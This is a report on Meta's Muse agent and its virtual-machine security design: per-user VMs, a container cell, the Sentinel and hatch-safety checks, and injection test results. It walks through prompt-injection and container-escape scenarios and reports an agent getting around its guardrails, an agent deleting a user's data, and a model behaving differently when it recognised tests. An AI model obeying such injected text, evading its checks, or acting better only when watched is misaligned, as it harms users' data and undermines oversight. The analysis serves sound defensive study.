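# Meta's Muse agent: its virtual-machine security design and the failures employees reported

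## What Muse is and how it came to launch

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A user messages Muse with a task, such as sending an email, booking a trip or filling in a form, and Muse does it through the user's own accounts. It works from a computer in Meta's cloud that serves only that user. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta calls the agent Hatch internally, and press reports from before the launch also use that name.

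A chatbot produces text and leaves the user to act on it. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) illustrates how an agent differs, using the example of a message from a coworker. A chatbot can help the user word a reply, while an agent can, at least in theory, read the message, work out what the user would probably want to say, and send the reply itself. The user can fix a chatbot's bad draft in half a minute, but can't edit an email the agent has already sent.

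Muse is built around a language model called Muse Spark. The model takes in text and produces text, including instructions for the next step of a task. Muse is the whole product, which adds a browser, a memory, stored logins and links to other services. Software carries out each step the model picks and returns the result so the model can pick the next one, until the task is finished or Muse needs something from the user.

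### What it does and what it connects to

The jobs vary a good deal in size. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), mentions selling a car for more money, lowering a bill, and adjusting a training plan when other parts of the user's life change. Muse can also turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list and keep track of what each dinner guest doesn't eat. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) also lists calls to customer service. In *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (2026), Stanciuc reported that human contractors placed some of the calls users made through Muse.

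Muse needs access to a user's apps to do any of this. Katie Paul of Reuters reports that it can link to email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps. Users choose which services to connect and can disconnect them at any time. They can also set limits within a service, such as letting Muse read mail but not send it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes permissions that can be limited to a single task, a single transaction or a fixed period. For purchases, Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which issues a single-use card number and keeps the real one hidden.

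Muse can also have access to features on a user's own devices. It can use a Mac's accessibility and screen-recording functions if the user turns them on, and it can access notifications on Android phones, according to a Meta spokesperson quoted in Ma's *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (2026).

Some companies don't want agents using their services. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has said that the bank won't let agents access customers' accounts to act on their behalf, and Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site, Ma reports. The restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios.

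Muse keeps working after the user closes the app because it doesn't run on the user's phone. It contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before sending an email or buying something. Meta also gives users a log of what the agent has done and plans to do. Still, much of Muse's work happens while nobody is watching, which is a large part of its appeal and also why its safeguards matter so much.

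Reuters describes Muse as modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose code anyone can read and run. OpenClaw had a following among enthusiasts by the spring of 2026, but Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had posted that an OpenClaw agent deleted some of her data after she gave it access to her email. Meta pitched Muse as a similar agent that needed no technical skill and came with protections already in place.

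### Four terms

Much of the argument over Muse is about where the agent runs and what it can access from there, so a few terms need explaining first.

A *virtual machine* is a computer made of software. One physical computer can run many of them, each with its own operating system, files and programs, and they are meant to be sealed off from one another. People who run Windows on a Mac this way are using a virtual machine, and a virus in that copy of Windows should not be able to reach the Mac. Every Muse user has a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, called the Muse Secure VM, which contains both the agent and the user's data.

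A *container* is a lighter kind of partition than a virtual machine. Programs inside it can use only the files and connections someone has given them, but they share the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. Muse uses both, running the agent and its tools in a container inside the user's virtual machine.

A *credential*, such as a password, shows an online service that a request comes from someone entitled to make it. Another example is the digital token a calendar app receives when its owner first signs in, which lets the app keep fetching appointments for months without asking for the password again. Anyone who holds a credential can generally do whatever its owner allowed it to do, so credentials need to be kept secret. An agent with a dozen connected accounts depends on about a dozen of them. Meta says that Muse can use these credentials without seeing them.

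In *internal testing*, a company's employees use a product before the public does, or use newer versions of it after release. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that built the agent, tested it first, and in July 2026 Meta extended the testing to other employees. Shopifreaks' *Meta is testing Hatch with employees* (2026) describes a memo, obtained by Business Insider, that told staff the agent had its own computer and would ask before doing anything sensitive.

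Meta encouraged its staff to use Hatch but did not require it, according to *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026), which draws on a WIRED report. Some employees liked the tool, but others were wary, partly because they had learned in April that Meta planned to train AI on their keystrokes, a programme it later paused.

Nearly everything outsiders know about Muse's early failures comes from posts these employees wrote for one another. They were well placed to notice faults, and Meta had asked them to look. But the company says employees have different versions of Muse from the public's, with some functions found only in them, so a fault an employee found may not have been in the public version.

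### The launch and the uptake

At launch, Muse was open only to people in the United States aged 18 or over. They could use it through an iPhone or Android app, at muse.ai, or in WhatsApp, and Meta promised support for its AI glasses soon. Basic use is free, and people who want more can subscribe for $20 or $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for "the vast majority of users". Muse carries no advertising, though Wang said Meta was looking at ways to earn money from commerce.

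Meta released the first version of the agent's model, Muse Spark, in April. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from Llama, the family of open models Meta had worked on until then. Version 1.3 followed on 2 September, six days before the agent. Wang said it would help pave the way for products such as personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

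The market-research firm Sensor Tower counted 10.9 million downloads of Muse in roughly its first 40 days, including 10.2 million in the United States, according to Ammon News' *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026). Only 11 other apps, most of them games, had ever passed 10 million American downloads in that time. ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million in the same period after its launch, according to *Meta AI助手Muse上线40天美国下载量破千万，仅11款应用曾达成该纪录* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

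Meta did a lot to bring this about by promoting Muse across its other apps, which together have 3.6 billion daily users, and by spending 39% of its own advertising budget on the agent in October, up from 23% in September.

Downloads are a poor guide to how many people have trusted Muse with anything. On 16 October, 2.5 million people used the app, the first time it had reached that level in a day, but this was less than a quarter of the downloads to date. A week after installing it, 30% of American users were still active, compared with an average of 19% for rival AI apps, so Muse kept a larger share of its users than rival apps did on average but still lost most of them. Neither figure measures how many users had connected an email account or a bank card, which we would need to know to judge how much harm a security failure could do. Download counts also exclude people who used Muse only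 on the web.

The later figures don't show how fast Muse has grown since. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reported on 18 November that the total was more than 10 million, and Ma repeated this three days later, but Sensor Tower's count had already passed 10 million in October.

### Timeline

- **8 April 2026:** Meta releases the first Muse Spark model.
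- **April 2026:** Meta delays the agent's release to make it more secure, by the later account of one of its vice presidents.
- **5 May 2026:** The Information reports that Meta is building a consumer version of OpenClaw under the internal name Hatch.
- **July 2026:** Meta gives Hatch to employees outside its superintelligence lab.
- **August 2026:** Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg publishes a 6,500-word essay that promises everyone a capable personal agent.
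- **24 August 2026:** The Information reports, from internal documents, that Meta could launch Hatch within weeks.
- **2 September 2026:** Meta releases Muse Spark 1.3.
- **8 September 2026:** Meta launches Muse in the United States, and Reuters reports the same day that employees have found security flaws in it.
- **23 September 2026:** Zuckerberg shows a device called the Muse Charm at the company's Connect event, and Stanciuc relays the Reuters report on human callers.
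- **16 October 2026:** Muse reaches 2.5 million daily users for the first time.
- **21 October 2026:** Press reports put downloads at 10.9 million, and IT之家 gives the agent's markets as the United States and Canada.
- **18 November 2026:** Reuters publishes a second and longer account of employees' complaints.
- **21 November 2026:** Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase and Amazon are keeping Muse and other agents out.

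### The dispute

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Paul that it was "impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake". Someone can also plant text in an email or web page to trick an agent that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection. Meta argues that Muse's design contains the harm when something goes wrong. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, which other users' agents cannot reach. A separate process on that machine, Sentinel, checks what the agent tries to do over the internet and can allow it, block it or ask the user. Meta said that later in 2026 it would add a version whose contents only the user could unlock.

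Employees said the agent mishandled the access it had. In launch week, some reported serious security flaws, including a case in which an agent got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal photos. By November, others feared that Muse was mixing up different people's accounts.

These positions don't directly contradict each other. A sealed virtual machine can keep one person's agent away from another person's data without stopping an agent from misusing the mailbox its own user connected. Preventing that misuse depends on Sentinel, the permissions and the user who answers the prompts. A report that Muse opened the wrong photos therefore counts against a different part of Meta's design than a report that it crossed from one account into another. The second kind of report, if true, would undermine Meta's central promise much more.

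## Meta's premise that the agent can be tricked

A prompt injection can arrive in an ordinary email. Suppose a user has asked Muse to go through the inbox every morning and deal with anything simple. One message looks like a delivery notice, but below the visible text the sender has added a paragraph in white letters on a white background. It tells the agent to first find the last three bank statements in the mailbox and forward them to a certain address. The user sees only the delivery notice, but an agent that fetches the email as plain text gets both, because plain text has no colour. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it sends the statements from the user's own account, so the attacker doesn't need a password or have to break into anything.

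The trick works because a language model takes in the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one long stretch of text. Developers label each part by its source and train models to put the user's words above an email's. But the labels are just more input, and the model's training to respect them can fail. Databases once had a similar problem with attackers who typed commands into web forms. Programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it would never run text from a form as a command. Nobody has found an equally dependable way to separate instructions from data inside a language model.

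A model also can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in an email. *SecFid*, a University of Illinois project on the side effects of injection defences, gives the example of a user who wants some product reviews translated into Spanish. One review contains an instruction to ignore the others and just call the product terrible. A hijacked model follows that instruction, while an overcautious one leaves it out, which defeats the attack but makes the translation incomplete. The right response is to translate the instruction along with everything else.

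Muse has a harder version of this problem, because its users often want it to act on what other people write. For example, "Please send the signed form by Friday" is an instruction from someone other than the user, but the user may want Muse to handle it.

### Planning for failure

In a launch-day post, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that any agent of this kind "will still make mistakes, and it will sometimes be attacked" through the data it reads, however strong its model. Staff at the lab had used Muse since early 2026. They gave it access to their inboxes, their calendars and a command line and let it run unattended. Sheasha admitted that this "didn't always work out as planned".

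Meta therefore assumed that the agent could be under attack at any moment, and designed the system to limit what a hijacked agent could do. The isolated container, the hidden credentials and Sentinel all serve this purpose. Sheasha expected this design to make mistakes much rarer and much less damaging.

Security engineers usually make the same assumption about software that handles hostile input. A single case of someone fooling Muse is consistent with Meta's premise, but a fooled agent that went on to do serious harm would be much stronger evidence against Meta, because the rest of the system exists to stop that.

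Meta also pays outsiders to report flaws that allow such attacks. On launch day it opened this bug bounty programme to anyone, after researchers in a private version had found problems for Meta to fix. The top award is $300,000, and a successful prompt injection that affects one user can earn up to $130,000. Meta would have little reason to offer an award for prompt injection if it thought its model immune, and the amount suggests that it takes even a single hijacked account seriously.

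### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta had published much of the reasoning behind this approach ten months before the launch. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", or large language models. Until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, Meta argued, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

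- It can process untrustworthy inputs, such as web pages or email from strangers.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world, for example by sending messages or making payments.

A session here means a period of work during which the model keeps the same text in its context. Meta adapted the idea from a similar rule for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and from the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta".

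The rule works because the most damaging attacks need all three properties. In Meta's example, an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot receives spam containing instructions to send the contents of the inbox to the attacker. The attack fails if Email-Bot reads mail only from trusted senders, since the instructions never reach it. It also fails if Email-Bot has no private data to steal. And if Email-Bot can write only to trusted recipients, or a person must check each draft, it can't send the stolen data to the attacker.

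Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties for a job must not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation". Meta also allowed an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opened anything sensitive.

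Muse has all three properties and could hardly do its job without them. It reads web pages and email from anyone, its virtual machine holds the user's data and credentials, and it sends messages and spends money.

A user can let Muse read mail but not send it, which keeps it from leaking data by email, but an agent with a web browser has other ways to leak data. For example, it can put stolen data into a web address and visit it, which delivers the data to whoever runs the site. Meta's 2025 post addresses this with the example of a travel assistant that can't visit web addresses it has put together itself and needs a person to confirm every booking.

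So Muse needs supervision under Meta's own rule, and Meta provides it through Sentinel and approval requests. Sentinel doesn't ask the user about everything, so Muse meets the rule only if Sentinel's own decisions count as a reliable means of validation. In 2025 Meta preferred ordinary software restrictions and human approval, and said it was still researching the use of one AI system to oversee another. It also conceded that a user might confirm a warning without reading it, and that human approval could be disruptive or ineffective for an agent working in the background, as Muse often does.

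Meta said that the Rule of Two also doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or against excessive privileges. An agent can send the wrong file to the wrong person with no attacker involved.

### Training and hatch-safety

The first defence is the model itself. Sheasha lists "inherent awareness of prompt injection" among the things Meta trained for when teaching the model to follow instructions over long tasks. Meta also uses adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training so that it learns to carry on with the user's task. If this works, the model that reads the delivery notice treats the hidden paragraph as part of the email and perhaps warns the user about it. This training applies wherever the model is used and doesn't interrupt anyone, but it only makes the wrong response less likely.

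The next defence is a process called hatch-safety, after Meta's internal name for the agent. At each step of a task, the agent sends the model a request containing the work so far and whatever the agent has just read, and the model responds with the next action. According to Sheasha, hatch-safety checks both requests and responses for injection attempts and other threats, using its own models and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. In the bank-statement example, hatch-safety could catch the hidden paragraph in the request. If it missed that, it could still detect the attack in the response, because forwarding bank statements is not part of tidying an inbox.

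Meta runs hatch-safety in the user's virtual machine but outside the runtime cell, the container that confines the agent. Meta expects untrusted data to end up in the cell, so a hijacked agent could reach any check that ran there. Using separate models for the checks also helps, because wording that fools the main model may not fool a different one. But the classifiers also process text written by attackers, who can tailor it to fool them.

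LlamaFirewall, an earlier set of open-source tools from Meta for protecting agents, gives a rough idea of what such checks can do. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta tested it on agents built from ten different language models. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with it. One of its classifiers, PromptGuard 2, caught 97.5% of the attacks in a private dataset when Meta set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless text.

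That is a large improvement, but an agent reads a lot of text. At those rates, a user who gets 100 harmless emails a day would see about one false alarm daily, and one injection in 40 would still get past the classifier. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. These figures are for LlamaFirewall, and hatch-safety's may be better or worse.

### Meta's test results

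Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives detailed results for the model without hatch-safety, Sentinel or any other protection around it. By the time Muse launched, the current version was 1.3. Axios reported that Meta promoted 1.3 as better at coding and agent tasks, but that does not necessarily make it harder to trick. The July figures are best read as a guide to how this family of models behaves under attack, not as a failure rate for Muse.

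Meta used three main tests. In all of them the user's request was innocent and the attack came through something the agent read.

AgentDojo is a public test in which attackers try to make an agent misuse its tools, for example to transfer money or leak data. Meta paired ordinary tasks with malicious goals and sampled 949 pairs. An automated attacker then tried to achieve each malicious goal, rewriting its attack after every failure.

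SWE-PI, which Meta built, tests coding agents. The attacker plants instructions in files the agent is likely to open, aiming to steal a secret key the testers left in the workspace. The easier version uses 21 short handmade tasks. The harder one, SWE-PI Agent, uses 50 realistic tasks from well-known Python projects and hides the instructions in documentation that a coding agent would routinely consult.

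The security company Gray Swan ran the third test, ART, using its own private collection of strong attacks. The test measured how often at least one of a given number of different attacks succeeded.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which an attack succeeded within the number of attempts shown. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were rival models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Test | Attempts | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
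|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1 | 11.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| AgentDojo | 5 | 33.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| SWE-PI Agent | 1 | – | 24.2 | 51.5 | 1.5 |
| SWE-PI Agent | 5 | – | 68.2 | 97.7 | 8.3 |
| Gray Swan ART | 1 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gray Swan ART | 10 | 31.8 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Gray Swan ART | 100 | 66.6 | 23.8 | 30.8 | 9.6 |

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) acknowledged that the first version of Muse Spark was susceptible to prompt injection and put it well behind its rivals on AgentDojo and ART. Meta described those results as a baseline for the future, because attackers couldn't yet exploit a user's connected accounts through the model. By July, attackers could do this, but version 1.1 was roughly level with the best models on AgentDojo.

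The number of attempts matters as much as the model, though. If each attempt has an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. Gray Swan measured 23.8%. Email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker can easily make 100 attempts on a particular victim or write to a million people. But real attackers may not learn why an attempt failed, and they face the whole of Muse instead of the bare model.

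The results on coding are much worse. Muse Spark 1.1 resisted every attack in the easier version of SWE-PI, but in the harder one it leaked the key in about a quarter of cases on the first attempt and in two-thirds within five attempts. One likely reason is that the attacker's text was in files meant to instruct whoever works on the project, so following their instructions is normally correct. Claude Opus 4.8 did far better on the same files.

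Using Muse to answer email is closer to the situation in AgentDojo. But Muse also writes and runs code, builds its own tools and works from files of detailed instructions, which Meta calls skills. If it downloads a stranger's software to finish a job, the coding results are relevant even to users who don't write code.

In July, two months before Muse came out, Meta itself wrote that safeguards in the model were "insufficient alone" for agents. It advised developers to restrict the tools an agent can use, isolate its workspace and filter what it sends out. It also promised more defences around the model if it launched a product for agents' work.

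Besides attacks, Meta tested risks that come from carelessness. Its SAVE-Bench puts a coding agent in a workspace with a hidden risk, or gives it vague or reckless instructions, and scores it on avoiding harm and warning the user. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 90.7% when the user gave one instruction and left it to work. The score fell to 35.3% when a simulated user kept talking to it, though this version had only 23 tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26.3%. In the single-instruction version, most of the model's failures came from not noticing a risk, because it almost always held back once it had noticed one.

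Laboratory results may make the model look safer than it is. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that the first Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before, according to Meta's April report. Meta then found signs that this had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. In July, on a separate test of malicious requests, roughly a tenth of Muse Spark 1.1's reasoning mentioned that the scenario might be a test or that the request might not be genuine. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would do worse against a real malicious email than it did in testing.

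### What testing can't rule out

Independent work suggests that better models are unlikely to stop agents from being tricked any time soon. In a public contest whose results came out in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reported that every model failed at least some of the time. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies helped design the contest.

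The contestants had to take over the agent without the user noticing. Muse's activity log is little protection against such an attack, since it helps only if the user sees something wrong in it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body, also warns that a system that resists known attacks may still have other weaknesses. In an account of its experiments published by NIST, the US standards agency, it advises testers to keep adapting their attacks. The low attack rate in July therefore shows only how Muse Spark 1.1 did against the attacks that Meta and Gray Swan had at the time, and a more inventive attacker might achieve more.

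### The safeguards in Muse Wonder

On 12 October 2026 Meta announced Muse Wonder, a more capable model that it said would soon power parts of Muse, starting with paying subscribers. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model as asking for clarification when needed and checking with the user before important actions. Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta also trained it not to share private information without permission. Meta called it "our most aligned model to date" and promised a fuller safety report.

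These behaviors are useful in an agent that handles other people's letters and money, but they depend on the model, and a successful injection changes what the model does. In the bank-statement example, an attacker could add a line claiming that the user had already given permission.

Two of the new model's selling points could also make attacks harder to contain. Meta says that Muse Wonder carries important context from one conversation to the next. The Rule of Two treats a new session as a clean start, but the session wouldn't be clean if the agent had saved part of a hostile email to its memory. Meta also trained the model to try other approaches when it is blocked. Users will want this when a booking site is down, but the model must not do the same when a safety check blocks it.

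Pogorelec reports that Meta recommends having a person confirm irreversible actions, such as forwarding a bank statement to a stranger, before the agent takes them.

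## Meta's case for the isolated virtual machine

Meta assumed that someone would eventually trick Muse, so it designed two barriers to limit what a tricked agent could reach. The outer barrier separates each user's virtual machine from everyone else's. The inner barrier, within the virtual machine, separates the agent from the software that guards it.

### One machine per user

Every user's machine runs Linux, and Sheasha describes it as a computer the user and the agent share. The phone apps and the website connect directly to it. The machine holds the master copy of everything the user puts into Muse, including the credentials for connected accounts. Muse sends some data out of the machine for the model to process and for telemetry, the technical records Meta uses to see how the product is running.

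Most online services keep all their customers' records in shared databases, and the software has to select the right customer's records for every request. One mistake in that code can show a customer somebody else's data. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, a program that goes wrong on one machine can reach only that customer's files unless it breaks out of the machine.

This barrier is only as strong as the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical server and keeps them apart. Muse's machines run on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). Meta says on its bug bounty page that a Muse agent holds a user's most sensitive data and that "we treat compromise of that boundary as a first-class security risk".

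XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, collects some of what early users found when they examined their machines. These had two virtual processors, about 7.7 GiB of memory and, in one case, about 100 GB of persistent storage, roughly what a modest laptop has. Meta doesn't guarantee these amounts. One user, Rohan Adwankar, also found a container running inside a virtual machine, as Meta had described, but this confirms the arrangement only for Adwankar's account.

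Adwankar saw Meta replace the entire virtual machine during an update and attach the old storage to the new machine, so the user's files stayed. This helps with security because Meta can fix a flaw in the operating system by swapping the machine, without waiting for the user to install anything. Swapping the machine helps less if an attacker has left something harmful among the saved files.

Muse's language model and web browser run outside its virtual machine. The model needs far more computing power than these machines have. Sheasha calls the machine a Linux box "with a browser", but according to XenoSpectrum's account of Meta's design, the browser runs in a separate virtualised environment and Muse reaches it through an intermediary. The agent gets the information it needs to use a page but can't freely run its own JavaScript code.

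Keeping the browser on a separate machine makes sense because browsers constantly run untrusted code from websites. If a web page exploited a flaw in the browser, it would take over a machine that doesn't store the user's credentials. But the user's own virtual machine then provides only part of the isolation between users, because Meta's browser and model services must also keep each user's data separate.

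### Two domains on one machine

Sheasha describes Muse's machine as "two isolated security domains on one box", because a hijacked agent with full control of the machine could copy the credentials and switch off the safety checks. Giving the agent full control would be the simplest design. On Linux, this means running it as root, the administrator account, which can read or change almost anything.

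One of them is the runtime cell. It contains the user's workspace and files, the tools the agent runs, and the Hatch daemon, the background program that carries out the steps the model picks. The other domain is everything on the virtual machine outside the cell, which Meta calls the host side. It contains hatch-safety, Sentinel, the service that manages credentials and a database of the agent's past work. ("Host" often means the physical server under a virtual machine, but here it means a part of the virtual machine.)

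Meta has put the agent's control program on the untrusted side, so an attacker who takes over the cell may be able to rewrite the agent itself. The attacker would still be subject to the checks on the host side.

Other companies are also adding virtual machines around their agents. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* explains that containers remain a good way to package software but are a doubtful last line of defence against an agent, which can write code, install packages and probe the systems around it. It also warns that isolation isn't enough without measures such as blocking network access by default and keeping credentials outside the agent's environment. Meta tries to do some of this with the two domains inside each user's virtual machine.

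### The restrictions on the runtime cell

Meta builds the cell with systemd-nspawn, a standard Linux tool for running containers. The blog post *A whirlwind tour of systemd-nspawn containers* (Quantum, 2025) compares it to Docker, the best-known container software, but notes that systemd-nspawn containers typically have a complete, writable file system, which makes them behave more like virtual machines. This suits an agent that needs the software it installs to still be there the next day.

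The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives programs in a container their own list of running processes, network connections and view of the disk. If a malicious program in the container listed the running processes, the list would include the agent and its tools, but not Sentinel or the credential service. Meta also adds several restrictions, each of which makes a different kind of attack harder.

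**Root in the cell has no special rights outside it.** The agent can be root in the cell, which it needs for jobs like installing software. Linux identifies accounts by number, and root is number 0, but the kernel translates the cell's 0 into the number of an ordinary, unprivileged account on the host. If a badly configured folder gave a root program in the cell a route to the host's files, the program would have only the access of an account that owns almost nothing, instead of an administrator's access to everything.

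The cell has a separate file system containing a full copy of Debian, a common version of Linux. Sheasha writes that the user's "more sensitive data" is on the host's file system instead. A program can search every folder in the cell without finding a stored password for a connected account. It can also delete or replace any system file there without stopping the security services, which run from their own copies.

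**The cell has a virtual network interface.** This software connection links the cell to the host side. Programs in the cell don't share the host's connection, so Meta can inspect or block their traffic on the host side, where they can't interfere. If they did share it, a malicious program could try to send stolen files straight to the internet or listen to what the security services were sending.

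**Meta filters the system calls.** A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. Linux has hundreds, and a flaw in the code behind any of them may let a program take control of the kernel. Blocking the calls Muse doesn't need keeps it from running some of that code.

Sheasha gives io_uring, a fast way to read and write data, as an example of something the filter blocks. A program using it puts a batch of requests into memory that it shares with the kernel, which then works through the batch. Those requests aren't separate system calls, so a filter can't check them one by one. The io_uring code has also had many security flaws. Blocking it slows Muse somewhat but removes both problems.

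**Meta withholds some of root's usual powers inside the cell.** Linux divides the authority of root, the administrator account, into about 40 powers called capabilities, and Sheasha names two that Meta withholds. CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets a program inspect and alter other accounts' programs while they run. Programmers use it to find bugs, but an attacker could use it to copy secrets from another program's memory or change what that program does. CAP_NET_ADMIN lets a program change network settings, including routes and firewall rules, which an attacker could use to try to steer traffic around Meta's checks.

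These restrictions overlap on purpose. For example, the cell's programs already can't see host-side processes, so withholding CAP_SYS_PTRACE matters most if that barrier fails. Meta gives io_uring and the two capabilities only as examples, so outsiders can't judge the whole filter from its post.

### A malicious program in the cell

Suppose a user asks Muse to turn a folder of old drawings into PDFs. Muse finds a free converter online, installs it in the cell and runs it. The converter works, but it also contains code that searches for valuable data. Suppose, as the worst case, that this code gets root in the cell.

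A user's experiment gives a good idea of what the program would find. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) recounts that Muse agreed to archive all the files it could see and send them to James's Google Drive. The files came to 6.8 GB unpacked and appeared to include the whole file system of the Linux environment that Meta had assigned to James, along with Muse's internal documentation, the code for its connectors and the scripts that launch the cell.

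The more personal files included MEMORY.md, a short sheet of facts about the user, their preferences and their commitments. Dated files held notes on day-to-day events. Other files held records and work logs for 113 subagents, the helpers Muse starts for parts of a job. Meta keeps its database of past work on the host side, but logs like these could still reveal a lot about someone's life, because a subagent that handled a user's email may have recorded some of it.

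James also found SSH keys, files that let one computer log in to another, but did not establish whether they were active or what they gave access to. If they opened anything important, they would be an exception to Meta's claim that the agent doesn't see real credentials, but they might equally be harmless leftovers. The claim is best understood as covering the logins to connected accounts, and nothing James published contradicts it for those logins.

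So the converter could read the drawings, everything else in the workspace, and Muse's notes on its user. It could also damage or delete them, though XenoSpectrum reports that Meta backs up users' data continuously. If Muse had just bought something, the converter might also find the single-use card number from that purchase, which would be of little use by then.

The converter could not directly open the credentials, the host's database or Sentinel's files. Sending any data it stole to the attacker would also be difficult if Sentinel worked as intended, since the traffic has to pass through Sentinel.

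#### Reaching the credentials

To read the credentials, the converter would have to escape the cell and gain enough privileges on the host side to open them. The obvious target is the kernel, which the cell and the host side share. The kernel enforces the cell's restrictions, so a program that takes control of it can ignore them.

Serious kernel flaws turn up often enough to worry about. Wiederhake, an engineer who works on Linux and virtualisation, lists three from 2026 alone in *The Good, the Bad, and the Container* (2026). One, GhostLock, had been in Linux since 2011, and a public attack program for it gives any user of a machine full root access in five seconds. Another, Copy Fail, dated from 2017, and ten lines of code can exploit it every time.

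The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-53362, was in the code that handles fragments of network traffic. To exploit it, a program must be able to create a network namespace, a private set of network connections like the one a container gets. Wiederhake notes that containers can do this by default. Programs in Muse's cell probably can too, since James found that Muse processes video in a smaller sandbox with no network access, built with bubblewrap, a tool that normally creates such a namespace.

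This doesn't show that the three attacks work on Muse. Meta can fix its kernel, and a good filter may block a step that an attack needs. But the filter has to allow the many system calls that the agent's ordinary software makes. A new flaw in the kernel code that handles those calls could give the converter control of the whole virtual machine, including the credentials and the checks on the agent.

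The converter could also attack the security services directly, because they have to accept requests from the cell for Muse to use connected accounts. If a service mishandled a malformed request, the converter might take over that service without compromising the kernel. The services are a smaller target than the kernel, but Meta wrote them for a new product, so they haven't had the decades of scrutiny that the kernel has.

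The attacker may not need the credentials. If Muse can send an email without seeing the password, a program that controls Muse may be able to send one too. The program could also plant false notes in the agent's memory, for example that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. The cell doesn't prevent this, because the agent has to be able to edit its own notes. Whether the email goes out then depends on Sentinel and on whether anyone asks the user.

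#### Reaching another user

Even with complete control of the virtual machine, the converter would have access to only one person's data. To reach another user's data this way, it would have to break through the hypervisor, either to the physical server or into another virtual machine on that server.

Escaping a virtual machine should be much harder than escaping a container. Course notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, explain that a container exposes the kernel's complicated system calls to the program inside, while a virtual machine exposes only a simulated processor and a few simulated devices. A virtual machine therefore gives an attacker less code to work on and fewer flaws to find. Researchers discover a way out of a virtual machine less than once a year, according to the notes.

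That rate may be out of date, since Koebler writes that Meta's engineers faced a spike in reported KVM escapes shortly before Muse's launch. The general comparison still holds, and it explains why Meta uses a container to protect a user's credentials but a virtual machine to protect users from one another.

The cell also helps protect other users. An attack on a hypervisor usually requires control of the virtual machine's kernel, so a program in the cell would normally have to break through two barriers in turn. But attackers can start without tricking anyone, because Muse is free and anyone who opens an account can ask their own agent to run a hostile program. Meta's outer barrier therefore has to withstand people who can attack from inside as often as they like.

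### What isolation can't prevent

In James's experiment, Muse moved 6.8 GB out of the machine through a connection its user had set up, without breaking any barrier. Muse also made a claim about escaping the container in one of its messages, but James did not demonstrate an escape and says the files can't prove anything about systems outside the environment.

James had asked Muse to export his own data to his own account. But an attacker could use a prompt injection to request the same export to a stranger's account, and the virtual machine would not make that impossible, because the agent would again be using access it was supposed to have. Muse is also using permitted access when it misunderstands an instruction and deletes the wrong emails. The mailbox is at Google or Microsoft, outside the virtual machine, and the user has given Muse permission to change it.

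Per-user isolation mainly limits how many people an attack can hurt. An attacker who hijacks one user's Muse has to start again to reach another user. This greatly benefits Meta, which has millions of users to protect, but it doesn't help a user whose hijacked agent has already forwarded their bank statements.
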